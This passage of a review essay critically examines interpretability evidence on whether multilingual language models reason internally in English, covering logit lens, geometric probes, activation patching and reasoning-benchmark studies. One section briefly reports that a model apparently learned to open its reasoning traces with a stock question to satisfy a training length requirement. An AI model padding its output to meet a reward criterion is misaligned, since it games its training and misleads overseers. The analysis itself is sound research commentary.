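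The probe may also miss languages that are present. Before fitting the clouds, Bayazit and colleagues apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, and keep enough directions to cover 98% of the variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, show how this step can go wrong. They tested 21 models with a related measure, the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. In every model with a high score, only two of a thousand or more directions were left at the peak layer.

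They then trained simple classifiers to identify the input language in those layers. Accuracy was no better than chance with the directions that the analysis had kept, but 96–99% with the directions it had discarded. The clouds therefore did not capture the difference between the languages.

Holmström and colleagues tested BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. Bayazit and colleagues used none of these models, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened in Llama-2 or Apertus. If it did, some of the apparent mixing would come from the method. English would also look weaker, because a probe that could not distinguish the 11 candidate languages would give each about 9%. Reporting how many directions remain at each layer, and whether the discarded ones identify the language, would settle this.

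### Disagreement without a ground truth

The results were fairly stable, which suggests the probes were not producing mostly noise. Neither instruction tuning nor changing the subject of the questions from science to the humanities made much difference. Adding candidate languages changed the height of the curves more than their shape. Most of the variation came from the choice of model and probe.

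The probes' results also differed during training. Bayazit and colleagues tracked OLMo-2 and Apertus from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, the geometric probe showed well-separated languages from the first checkpoint, while the decoded language became more consistent over roughly the first 20–30% of training. In Apertus, both measures changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training. But the two probes seldom identified the same leading language in either model, and least often in Apertus.

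Stable results do not make a probe accurate, because a biased instrument can produce the same error every time. Bayazit and colleagues warn that nobody can observe a model's latent language directly, so there is no ground truth to check the estimates against. They can show that the probes disagree, but not which probe, if any, best reflects the model's computation. Averaging the probes would not help either, because they measure different properties of the hidden state. The raw lens measures which words the state points towards, while the geometric probe measures which language's typical inputs the state resembles.

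I therefore think it is well supported that English can be decoded from this layer in several models, but that the models work in English at this layer is an interpretation. The comparison between Llama-2 and Apertus is somewhat more reliable than either model's absolute score, because English is weaker in Apertus on both the controlled tasks and the geometric probe.

### Sorting tokens by script and function word

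A simpler way to do without an answer list is the vocabulary sorting described earlier. *Language Defaults Before Content* reads Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, at the colon after the name of the target language, where the translation of a sentence is about to begin. Its three groups of tokens, or masks, differ in what they can distinguish:

| Mask | What it can distinguish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
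| Tokens in one script | Russian or Chinese from English | English from Norwegian or German |
| Characters exclusive to one of two related languages, such as æ and ø against ä and ö | Norwegian from Swedish | words without those letters |
| English-only function words | English from Norwegian | English nouns and verbs, and the intended meaning |

The script mask starts fairly high for Latin, at about 0.50 in the early layers. This value is probably weak evidence of what the model will output, because many tokens in the vocabulary use Latin letters and the lens tends to return something close to noise in those layers. The later rise is more informative. Byte tokens could cause a different error. They have no script of their own, so the mask would undercount a language whose characters the tokenizer spells in bytes, unless it handled them separately.

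The characters in the second mask distinguish Norwegian from Swedish, but other languages use them too. Danish also has æ and ø, and German has ä and ö, so a rise in ø rules out Swedish but does not prove that the language is Norwegian. Many Norwegian words also contain neither æ nor ø. The level of this mask is therefore not the probability that the model is about to write Norwegian, though a rise still helps show when Norwegian separates from Swedish.

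The function-word mask provides the best evidence of English here, but the position being tested probably raises its score. English sentences often begin with "the", "in" or "a", so these words are likely candidates after the colon. If a middle layer favoured "Scientists" instead, that would add nothing to the score, even though the word is just as English. The same mask might show much less English in the middle of a sentence or after the opening quotation mark of a word-translation prompt.

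The masks can establish that English becomes readable at about layer 16 in this model, even with text that nobody chose for its single-token answers, but not that an English version of the answer comes first. The word tasks and the masks therefore support different parts of the English-first pattern, and both depend on the logit lens.

### Changing the language and the concept separately

Activation patching tests whether information in a hidden state affects the output. Dumas and colleagues copied the last hidden state of a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese one in Llama-2-7B. Copying it before layer 12 had almost no effect. From layer 12, the output switched to Italian, and from about layer 16 it also switched to the concept from the German-to-Italian prompt.

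To find out why, they copied states from prompts with no sensible task, in which every example paired random concepts in random languages. Up to layer 11, this didn't reduce the accuracy of the real translation. In those layers, the state at the opening quotation mark seems to hold little more than the information that an answer goes there. This independently supports the logit-lens finding that neither language's answer is visible in the early layers.

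Dumas and colleagues then moved the patch from the end of the prompt to the word that the model had to translate. Suppose the model has to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They replaced the hidden states at the last token of the French word with states for "book" from the German prompt, from a chosen layer through all later ones. When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so the patch had changed the concept but not the output language.

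This result is compatible with two designs. The model might represent concepts separately from languages, or it might represent a German "book" and have a specific route from German to Chinese. The averaging experiment described earlier was meant to decide between them. If the state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is roughly a sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average over $k$ languages is

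$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging leaves the concept part intact but mixes the language parts. This fits the earlier result that averaging made the correct Chinese word more likely.

To test whether averaging any five prompts would help by removing noise, Dumas and colleagues averaged five prompts that had different examples but the same pair of languages. The probability did not increase, so the gain came from using several languages. The gain also appeared in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya-23-8B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2.

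The separation between language and concept was less consistent. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 showed a smaller peak for the right concept in the inserted language, which suggests that these models compute the two in partly overlapping layers. The claim of a shared concept representation therefore generalises better than the claim that models compute language before concept, although a shared representation could still be biased towards English.

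### Which patching results depend on the first token

All of these translation results use first-token scoring. Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of the listed synonyms' first tokens and ensure that the sets they compare don't overlap. This prevents confusion between the two concepts in an experiment, but a concept can still be confused with a third word that has the same first token, as "organ" and "organizer" may.

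Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging test with whole words. They tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a mainly European model, at 26 points in its training, using 256 noun pairs that covered 398 concepts. For each patch, they averaged hidden states over many language pairs, leaving out English and both languages of the prompt that received the patch. They counted a success only if the model wrote the complete expected word.

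For most language pairs, translation with the averaged state was at least as accurate as ordinary translation, even early in training, so the main result doesn't depend on first-token scoring. But the outputs showed that some of the gains reflected a change in behaviour instead of better translation. Without a patch, the model tended to copy the French "coin", which means "corner", into English unchanged. It also translated "femme" as "woman" where the data set expected "wife". Averaging over other languages can favour the intended sense because their words are not ambiguous in the same way.

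Part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found, which they compare to a majority vote, may come from resolving ambiguous words. The German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, while the Spanish "castillo" cannot mean a lock. Averaging the two would make the castle meaning clearer without improving the model's ability to translate it. Averaging still requires the languages to share a representation, so this explanation affects the size of the gain more than the conclusion. Körner and her co-authors scored whole words but accepted only one answer, so they counted valid synonyms as errors.

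Having the model write definitions avoids word scoring. In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, an earlier version of the patching study, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that they had looked only for words that name the concept. For the later paper, they gave the model several words with short definitions, such as "apple" and "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", followed by a new word. They replaced the hidden states for the new word with an average for a different concept and let the model write as many tokens as necessary.

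They compared the patched definitions with BabelNet's, using a separate model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The patched definitions were about as good as those the tested model wrote when it received the word normally, and sometimes better. Averaging the inserted states over several languages gave slightly better scores than using one language. States from translation prompts and definition prompts worked about equally well, so the shared representation does not seem specific to one task.

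Similarity scores can miss factual mistakes, since a description of another fruit may still score close to the correct definition of a lemon. The concepts also come from the same 200 picturable words as the translation tests. Even so, this is the strongest evidence in the paper that the inserted state carries a meaning, not just a likely first token.

### Whether language really comes before content

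*Language Defaults Before Content* also uses patching, and scores complete sentence translations. It finds sentences that Gemma 3 translates well in one direction and badly in the other, then copies the last hidden state from the prompt for the good direction into the prompt for the bad one. As a control, it copies a state from an unrelated sentence that the model also translated well.

For six pairs of directions where the good translation was into English, the results changed abruptly between layers 15 and 16. A patch at layer 15 raised the similarity to the correct English text by 8.0 points on chrF++, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, and a patch at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. The unrelated sentence produced nearly the same gains, 7.8 and 28.5 points, so the copied state was making the model write English but added no information about the content. At layer 17,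 the state from the matching sentence began to do better than the unrelated one, so the content was now having an effect.

Other target languages mostly took effect much later, at layers 22–24, and much less reliably. Outputs switched language in 68–94% of the English cases, compared with 44% when the patch went from a Chinese translation into a Khmer one and 12% for Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B also showed an English signal first, then content, then a specific target language, though the steps were less distinct in Llama.

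This appears to conflict with the finding that Llama-2 determines the output language before the concept, but the choice of Italian may explain the difference. In Gemma, translations into widely used Latin-script languages switched at layers 15–17, close to where English did. Dumas and colleagues inserted an Italian prompt into a Chinese one, so they may have measured an early preference for such languages as a group. Inserting the Chinese prompt into the Italian one would show whether Chinese takes effect as early. The task also matters. Dumas and colleagues cite work by Fierro and colleagues (2025) that found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

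The whole-sentence results are the best evidence for an early English signal among results that don't rely on decoding a middle layer. However, the prompts that supplied this signal had asked for English, so its presence in their hidden states is unsurprising. If the model defaults to English, the signal must also be present when the prompt asks for Norwegian or Russian, and the evidence for those cases still comes mainly from the logit lens. A more direct test would copy the layer-16 state from a prompt that asks for Russian into one that names no target language and see whether the model continues in English.

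## Why reasoning benchmarks are hard to read with the logit lens

Translating "fleur" takes one step, but people who ask whether a model thinks in English often have in mind tasks that take several steps, such as solving a mathematics problem or combining two facts. Benchmarks for such tasks exist in many languages, but they are hard to study directly with the logit lens because their answers rarely have the properties that make 花 and "flower" easy to compare.

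### Three conditions for a readable answer

A logit-lens reading can show the language of an answer only if three things are true:

1. A single token identifies the answer.
2. The answer is predictable at a position the researcher knows in advance, so that it is clear which hidden state to read.
3. The answer differs between languages, so its token belongs to only one of them.

Wendler and colleagues chose words that fit these conditions. Benchmark designers have a different priority, which is easy grading, and an answer that looks the same in every language is the easiest kind to grade. Four common formats compare as follows:

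| Answer format | One token? | Known position? | Marks a language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | no | no | yes, after a few words |
| The number 42 | depends on the tokenizer | only if the prompt asks for it directly | usually not |
| Option letter, such as B | yes | yes | no |
| Named entity, such as Ottawa | often not | yes, in a direct question | only where spellings differ |

A written explanation can correctly start with many different words, such as "First", "Each", "The" or a person's name, so a low probability for any one of them means little. Classifying short continuations by language avoids this problem, but it identifies only the language of the text, and a model could write a German explanation of a sum it had already worked out in some other way.

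The answer 42 has the same tokens whether the question is in German, Chinese or Swahili, so the start-token sets for these languages overlap completely. This is true both for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, which split numbers into single digits and so use two tokens for 42, and for Llama 3, which has tokens for numbers of up to three digits. Some scripts have their own digits (४२ in Devanagari), but their users often write 42 as well.

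Option letters are the easiest answers to read because a letter such as "B" is one token and comes straight after "Answer:". But the letter doesn't belong to any particular language, and a method that sorts tokens by script would count it as Latin even in a question written entirely in Thai. Russian or Japanese option labels would correct the script, but the script would then reflect only the prompt's format, not how the model chose its answer.

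Named entities are the answers most like the words in the Llama-2 study. The capital of Canada is "Ottawa" in English, French and Dutch, so the answer doesn't distinguish those languages. The Chinese name, 渥太华, identifies the language but takes several tokens in many vocabularies. The first token can also be misleading. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on. It answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica), and both names begin with the same token.

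### A problem about tennis balls

MGSM, a widely used multilingual mathematics benchmark, has 250 grade-school problems that professional translators put into ten languages besides English. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), which introduced it, gives a German example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each, and the task is to find how many he has now. The answer is 11, and MGSM uses Arabic numerals for answers in every language.

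A model that splits numbers into digits represents 11 as "1" followed by "1". The first token could also begin 10, the wrong answer a careless reader gets by adding 5, 2 and 3. First-token scoring would give full credit to a layer that favoured 10.

A researcher can fix the answer's position by asking for the number directly, so that it comes right after "Antwort:" ("answer"), but this removes the written steps that many problems need. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, solved 18.8% of the German problems this way, compared with 49.2% when it wrote out its steps in German. Newer models do better without steps, but many problems still need them.

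The German and English solutions both end in 11, after the same steps: 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Using number words would not help much to tell the languages apart, because the German word for eleven, "elf", is also an English word and shares the possible starting tokens "e" and "el" with "eleven".

One can estimate how much a correct answer reveals about the language of the steps. For an answer $a$, the odds that the steps were in English and not German are

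$$\frac{P(\text{English} \mid a)}{P(\text{German} \mid a)} = \frac{P(a \mid \text{English})}{P(a \mid \text{German})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{English})}{P(\text{German})}$$

PaLM solved 53.6% of the German problems with English steps and 49.2% with German ones. If both languages were equally likely beforehand, a correct answer raises the probability that the steps were in English from 50% to 52%. This calculation is for written steps, whose language anyone can check by reading them. Hidden steps can't be checked this way, and there is no reason to expect the final answer to be better evidence of their language.

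### Steps without a fixed place

Looking for the intermediate 6 instead of the final 11 may not help, because a model could add 5 + 3 + 3 and never compute 6. It could also compute 6 while reading the question, or only just before writing it. Like 11, the numeral 6 is the same in English and German, so a researcher trying to identify the language would need to track words such as "cans" or "Dosen", which need not appear at any particular layer or position.

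Longer problems make reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) harder to match across languages. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's traces averaged 282 sentences in English and 124 in French on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. There is no obvious way to match the fiftieth sentence of an English trace with a sentence in the French one.

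The trace may not be in the expected language either. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models told to reason in the user's language may still default to their preferred one, typically English. A trace may also mix languages, in which case even the written reasoning has no single language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models mix English and Chinese more on harder questions, and that allowing both languages gave significantly better accuracy on a set of mathematics problems than forcing the model to use one.

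Artificial tasks avoid some of these problems. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on chains of up to four invented facts, with 100 possible entities at each link. Trained classifiers could recover all the intermediate entities from the hidden states at the last token before the answer, but had low accuracy at other positions. Later links depended on deeper layers. This unusually tidy result depends on a format in which every question has the same structure and a known list of steps.

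*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) applies the same idea to real facts in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. A typical question asks for the currency of the country a person comes from, so the model has to find the country first. The study uses activation patching to look for attention heads that carry the country into the final answer. Patching can show whether the languages share a mechanism, and it doesn't require decoding any word, but it needs questions whose intermediate step is known in advance.

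### When the answer appears

Liu and colleagues tried to measure the reasoning a model does before writing it down. They tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on MGSM and translated AIME problems in 11 languages. They steered each model to write its reasoning trace in the language of the question. They then cut the trace at intervals of 10% of its sentences (5% for AIME), starting at 0%, and made the model give a number immediately.

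Their latent reasoning score combines two quantities. For a trace cut at fraction $r$, $a(r)$ is the accuracy, and $g(r)$ is the share of correct answers where the number already appears in the visible part:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1 - g(r)\big)\,dr$$

A model scores highly if it often gives the right number before the trace contains it.

| Questions | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
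| MGSM, English | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| MGSM, Swahili | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| AIME, English | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Without any reasoning steps, the models solved about 20% of the MGSM problems on a single attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. On AIME, they rarely reached the answer before writing it.

The score is a little generous because it checks only for the final number. If the visible trace already includes the 6 balls in the cans, the model has one easy addition left, yet a correct 11 counts as fully latent. The score also depends on how early a model writes its answer. Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, had higher accuracy across the cuts than the 32B model above, but scored only 0.11 on English MGSM. It tended to write the answer within the first fifth of the trace and then keep going.

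Some of the early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues changed one number in each of the problems that the models had solved without steps, and the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. That figure slightly overstates memorisation, since about a tenth of the edits didn't change the correct answer. Accuracy on reworded problems was usually above 70%, which suggests that the models weren't only recalling the wording.

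Liu and colleagues separately used the logit lens to record how highly each layer ranked the first token of the correct number. The curves were very similar in all 11 languages, which the researchers interpret as evidence of a largely language-independent mechanism.

A steep improvement in the correct answer's rank could mean only that the model is predicting a number, which is equally true in every language. These models are based on Qwen2.5, whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the first token of a number is its first digit. Only 15.2% of MGSM answers and none of the AIME answers have just one digit. If a layer ranks the ten digits above all other tokens but doesn't distinguish among them, the correct digit will rank between fifth and sixth on average, out of about 150,000 tokens. Plotting the rank of a randomly chosen wrong digit as well would show how much of the improvement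 reflects the answer.

They also describe the hidden reasoning as converging on an English-centred pathway, a claim based on a different measurement. They used cosine similarity to compare the hidden state at the end of each partial trace with the one from the English version of the same problem. Hidden states for languages with a lot of training data, such as German and Chinese, were more similar to the English ones than those for Swahili or Telugu were. In German, the similarity was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so it did not come simply from reaching the same correct number.

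Similarity to English doesn't make English the centre. German's similarity to English is compared with its average similarity to the nine other languages, which include Swahili and Telugu. Its similarity to English could exceed that average just because English is well represented in the training data, and its similarity to French or Spanish might exceed it too. Repeating the analysis with French as the reference language would test this. The experiment measures when the answer appears, and its logit-lens component can't distinguish languages.

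### Answer choices in two languages

A multiple-choice question offers a way to put the language back. The letter B has no language, but the text of option B does. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, used the letters to grade the models' output, and the full option texts to study the layers in between. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on three benchmarks:

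- **Belebele:** reading comprehension, 122 languages.
- **mMMLU:** knowledge and problem solving, 15 languages.
- **mHellaSwag:** choosing the most sensible continuation, 10 languages.

Each option was scored at every fourth layer, both in the question's language and in English translation, using the length-adjusted product of its token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the two scores is positive if the option scores higher in the question's language and negative if it scores higher in English.

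In the smaller models (Gemma 2B and 9B and Qwen 3B), the ratio favoured the question's language in early layers, English in the middle and the question's language again at the end. In Gemma 27B, the ratio favoured the question's language from layer 22 onwards, and the larger Qwen models showed a similar trend. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models work more in separate spaces for each language. The correct option also ranked first more often than chance, particularly in higher layers, and the English versions were usually more accurate and more stable.

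The prompt complicates the comparison. It lists the options in the question's language but not in English, so a model can copy only the original wording, and a larger model may simply be better at preparing to copy. The model also has to answer with a letter, so it is not about to write the option text in either language. The published templates are in English, which suggests that an English instruction accompanied every question and could have pushed the middle layers toward English.

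Tokenization may also contribute to one of the paper's main results, that languages where the models more strongly preferred the question's language tended to have lower accuracy. On mHellaSwag, the correlation was −0.9 for all three Qwen models. Lim and colleagues attribute this to models leaving the shared space and losing access to what they know in English. But a length-adjusted score can favour words that the tokenizer splits into many predictable pieces, and languages with such words often have less training data, which would lower their accuracy anyway. This could produce a negative correlation even if the hidden states were equally English in every language. The ten translations in mHellaSwag were also automatic, and bad translations would lower accuracy by themselves.

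Their steering experiment is more persuasive. They took 50 questions from each benchmark in English and another language, and averaged the difference between the two hidden states at the end of the prompt. Adding this difference at a middle layer made Gemma 2B more accurate on other questions, and subtracting it made the model worse. The larger models benefited less. Here it helps that option letters don't belong to a language. The model answers with a letter with or without steering, so the improvement can't come from letting it write in English.

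The layer scores thus measure which language's wording of the answer is favoured, and at roughly which layer the correct option becomes readable. Steering experiments also show that an English-like hidden state can help a small model choose. Neither result shows that the steps between question and choice took place in English.

### Facts that get lost on the way out

Factual questions suit the logit lens better than most reasoning tasks, since the answer comes at a known position and its wording often differs between languages. Wang and colleagues built a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, with questions such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". They left out relations with several correct answers, such as which country borders another.

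The correct answer's rank in the question's language was compared with the rank of its English version at each layer of Llama-2-7B and BLOOM-560M. In Llama-2, both ranks improved from about layer 12. At layer 28, the English version's rank began to worsen while the rank in the question's language kept improving. In BLOOM, these changes began at layers 15 and 19. Names spelled alike in both languages would have narrowed the gap between the two ranks.

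Wang and colleagues then examined questions that the models answered correctly in English but not in the other language. In one Spanish example, Llama-2 gave The Hague as the capital of the Netherlands. The English "Amsterdam" had ranked first in the middle-to-upper layers, and the wrong Spanish name overtook the right one only near the end. They argue that the model had found the fact but failed to express it in Spanish.

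A rank belongs to one token, so these curves presumably follow the beginning of each name. One of the paper's comparison methods gives an idea of how incomplete that is. Wang and colleagues took the top token at layer 30 of Llama-2, translated it into the question's language and graded the result:

| Question language | Ordinary output | Top token at layer 30, translated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.41% | 43.05% |
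| Spanish | 78.44% | 28.42% |
| Chinese | 53.88% | 1.67% |
| Average of 12 languages | 71.47% | 13.93% |

English questions lost almost half their accuracy even though they needed no translation, so the paper's explanation, that translating single tokens is unreliable, does not explain their loss. Many of the tokens were probably fragments of names. For Chinese questions, the translator may also often have received part of a Chinese word, because by layer 30 the model has begun to switch away from English.

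A more successful method replaced the final layers with a linear approximation, fitted to cases the model had answered correctly. This raised average accuracy from 71.47% to 76.08%. Wang and colleagues chose some settings to maximise accuracy, apparently on the same facts, so the gain may be slightly inflated. The result still supports their claim that some errors arise late in the model.

This experiment measures when the answer appears and which language's version of it ranks higher. It comes closest to the original word tasks, mainly because recalling one fact involves little reasoning.

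### The first token of a reasoning trace

Another option is to ignore the answer and look at where the reasoning starts. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained CAT-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write its reasoning in Japanese. It did so on every problem tested, even when the instructions were in English. Jinnai started from Swallow, a Japanese-adapted Qwen-3 that almost always reasoned in English on English problems.

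Jinnai applied the logit lens to the first token of the trace. He used 50 prompts each from HumanEval (programming) and from English and Japanese versions of GPQA (graduate-level science), plus 30 from AIME 2026. Because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters, he counted only English against non-English tokens. The table gives CAT-Thinking's average preference for non-English tokens minus Swallow's:

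| Benchmark | Middle layers (40–70% of depth) | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, English | −0.098 | +0.435 |
| GPQA, Japanese | −0.053 | +0.569 |
| AIME 2026 | +0.021 | +0.341 |
| HumanEval | +0.033 | +0.553 |

Training to reason in Japanese made a large difference at the end of the network and hardly any in the middle. Jinnai says the change is not just a surface effect, partly because CAT-Thinking's top tokens looked Japanese from early layers on. But he also notes that the two models' curves are similar except in the last few layers, and the averages suggest that most of the change happened there.

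The first token reveals little about the reasoning, because CAT-Thinking opens 84.8% of its traces with a stock question about whether it has permission to solve the problem. Jinnai suspects that the model learned this as an easy way to meet a minimum length during training. On AIME, every trace starts like this, so the lens reads the beginning of a question that has nothing to do with the mathematics. The stock question doesn't fully explain the late difference, since only 31% of HumanEval traces use it and the difference there is among the largest. In each case, though, the lens measures which language's tokens the model favours just before it starts to write.

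*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used a similar approach on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, recording the script of the top token at each layer and averaging over the puzzles. For Hindi puzzles in a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Latin script dominated until the final layers, whether the puzzle had two, five or eight people. The paper describes this as consistent with earlier evidence that Llama models think in English. However, many other languages also use Latin script, and the result doesn't show which tokens, if any, were related to solving the puzzle.

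### Do these measures need to find the language of reasoning?

This standard is arguably too strict. None of these four main experiments identifies the language of the reasoning, but many practical questions don't require that. A developer whose model gives wrong capitals in Spanish needs to know whether the fact is missing or gets lost in the last layers, because the two problems need different fixes. Someone who relies on reasoning traces to monitor a model wants to know whether it has the answer before it writes the steps. A numeric answer helps here because it looks the same in every language, so the researcher can compare 11 languages without worrying about translation or synonyms.

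This objection is right about the measurements, but it doesn't justify describing them as evidence about the language of thought, which is how most readers will understand phrases such as "English-centered latent reasoning pathway." When 11 appears early in the logit lens output, it is evidence that the model did the arithmetic early, and a high score for an English answer choice is evidence about that choice.

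A two-fact question might allow a more direct test. Suppose a Chinese prompt asks for the currency of the country where a certain person was born, and the country is Japan. The answer is the yen, and the intermediate step is "Japan" or 日本. A researcher could choose countries whose names are single tokens in both languages. If "Japan" became probable before 日本 and before any currency, that would be evidence about an intermediate step. The researcher could then test whether that hidden state affects the answer by replacing it with the one from a question about someone born in Brazil and checking whether the answer changes to the Brazilian real. This method would cover only reasoning whose steps a researcher can list beforehand, which excludes most AIME problems.
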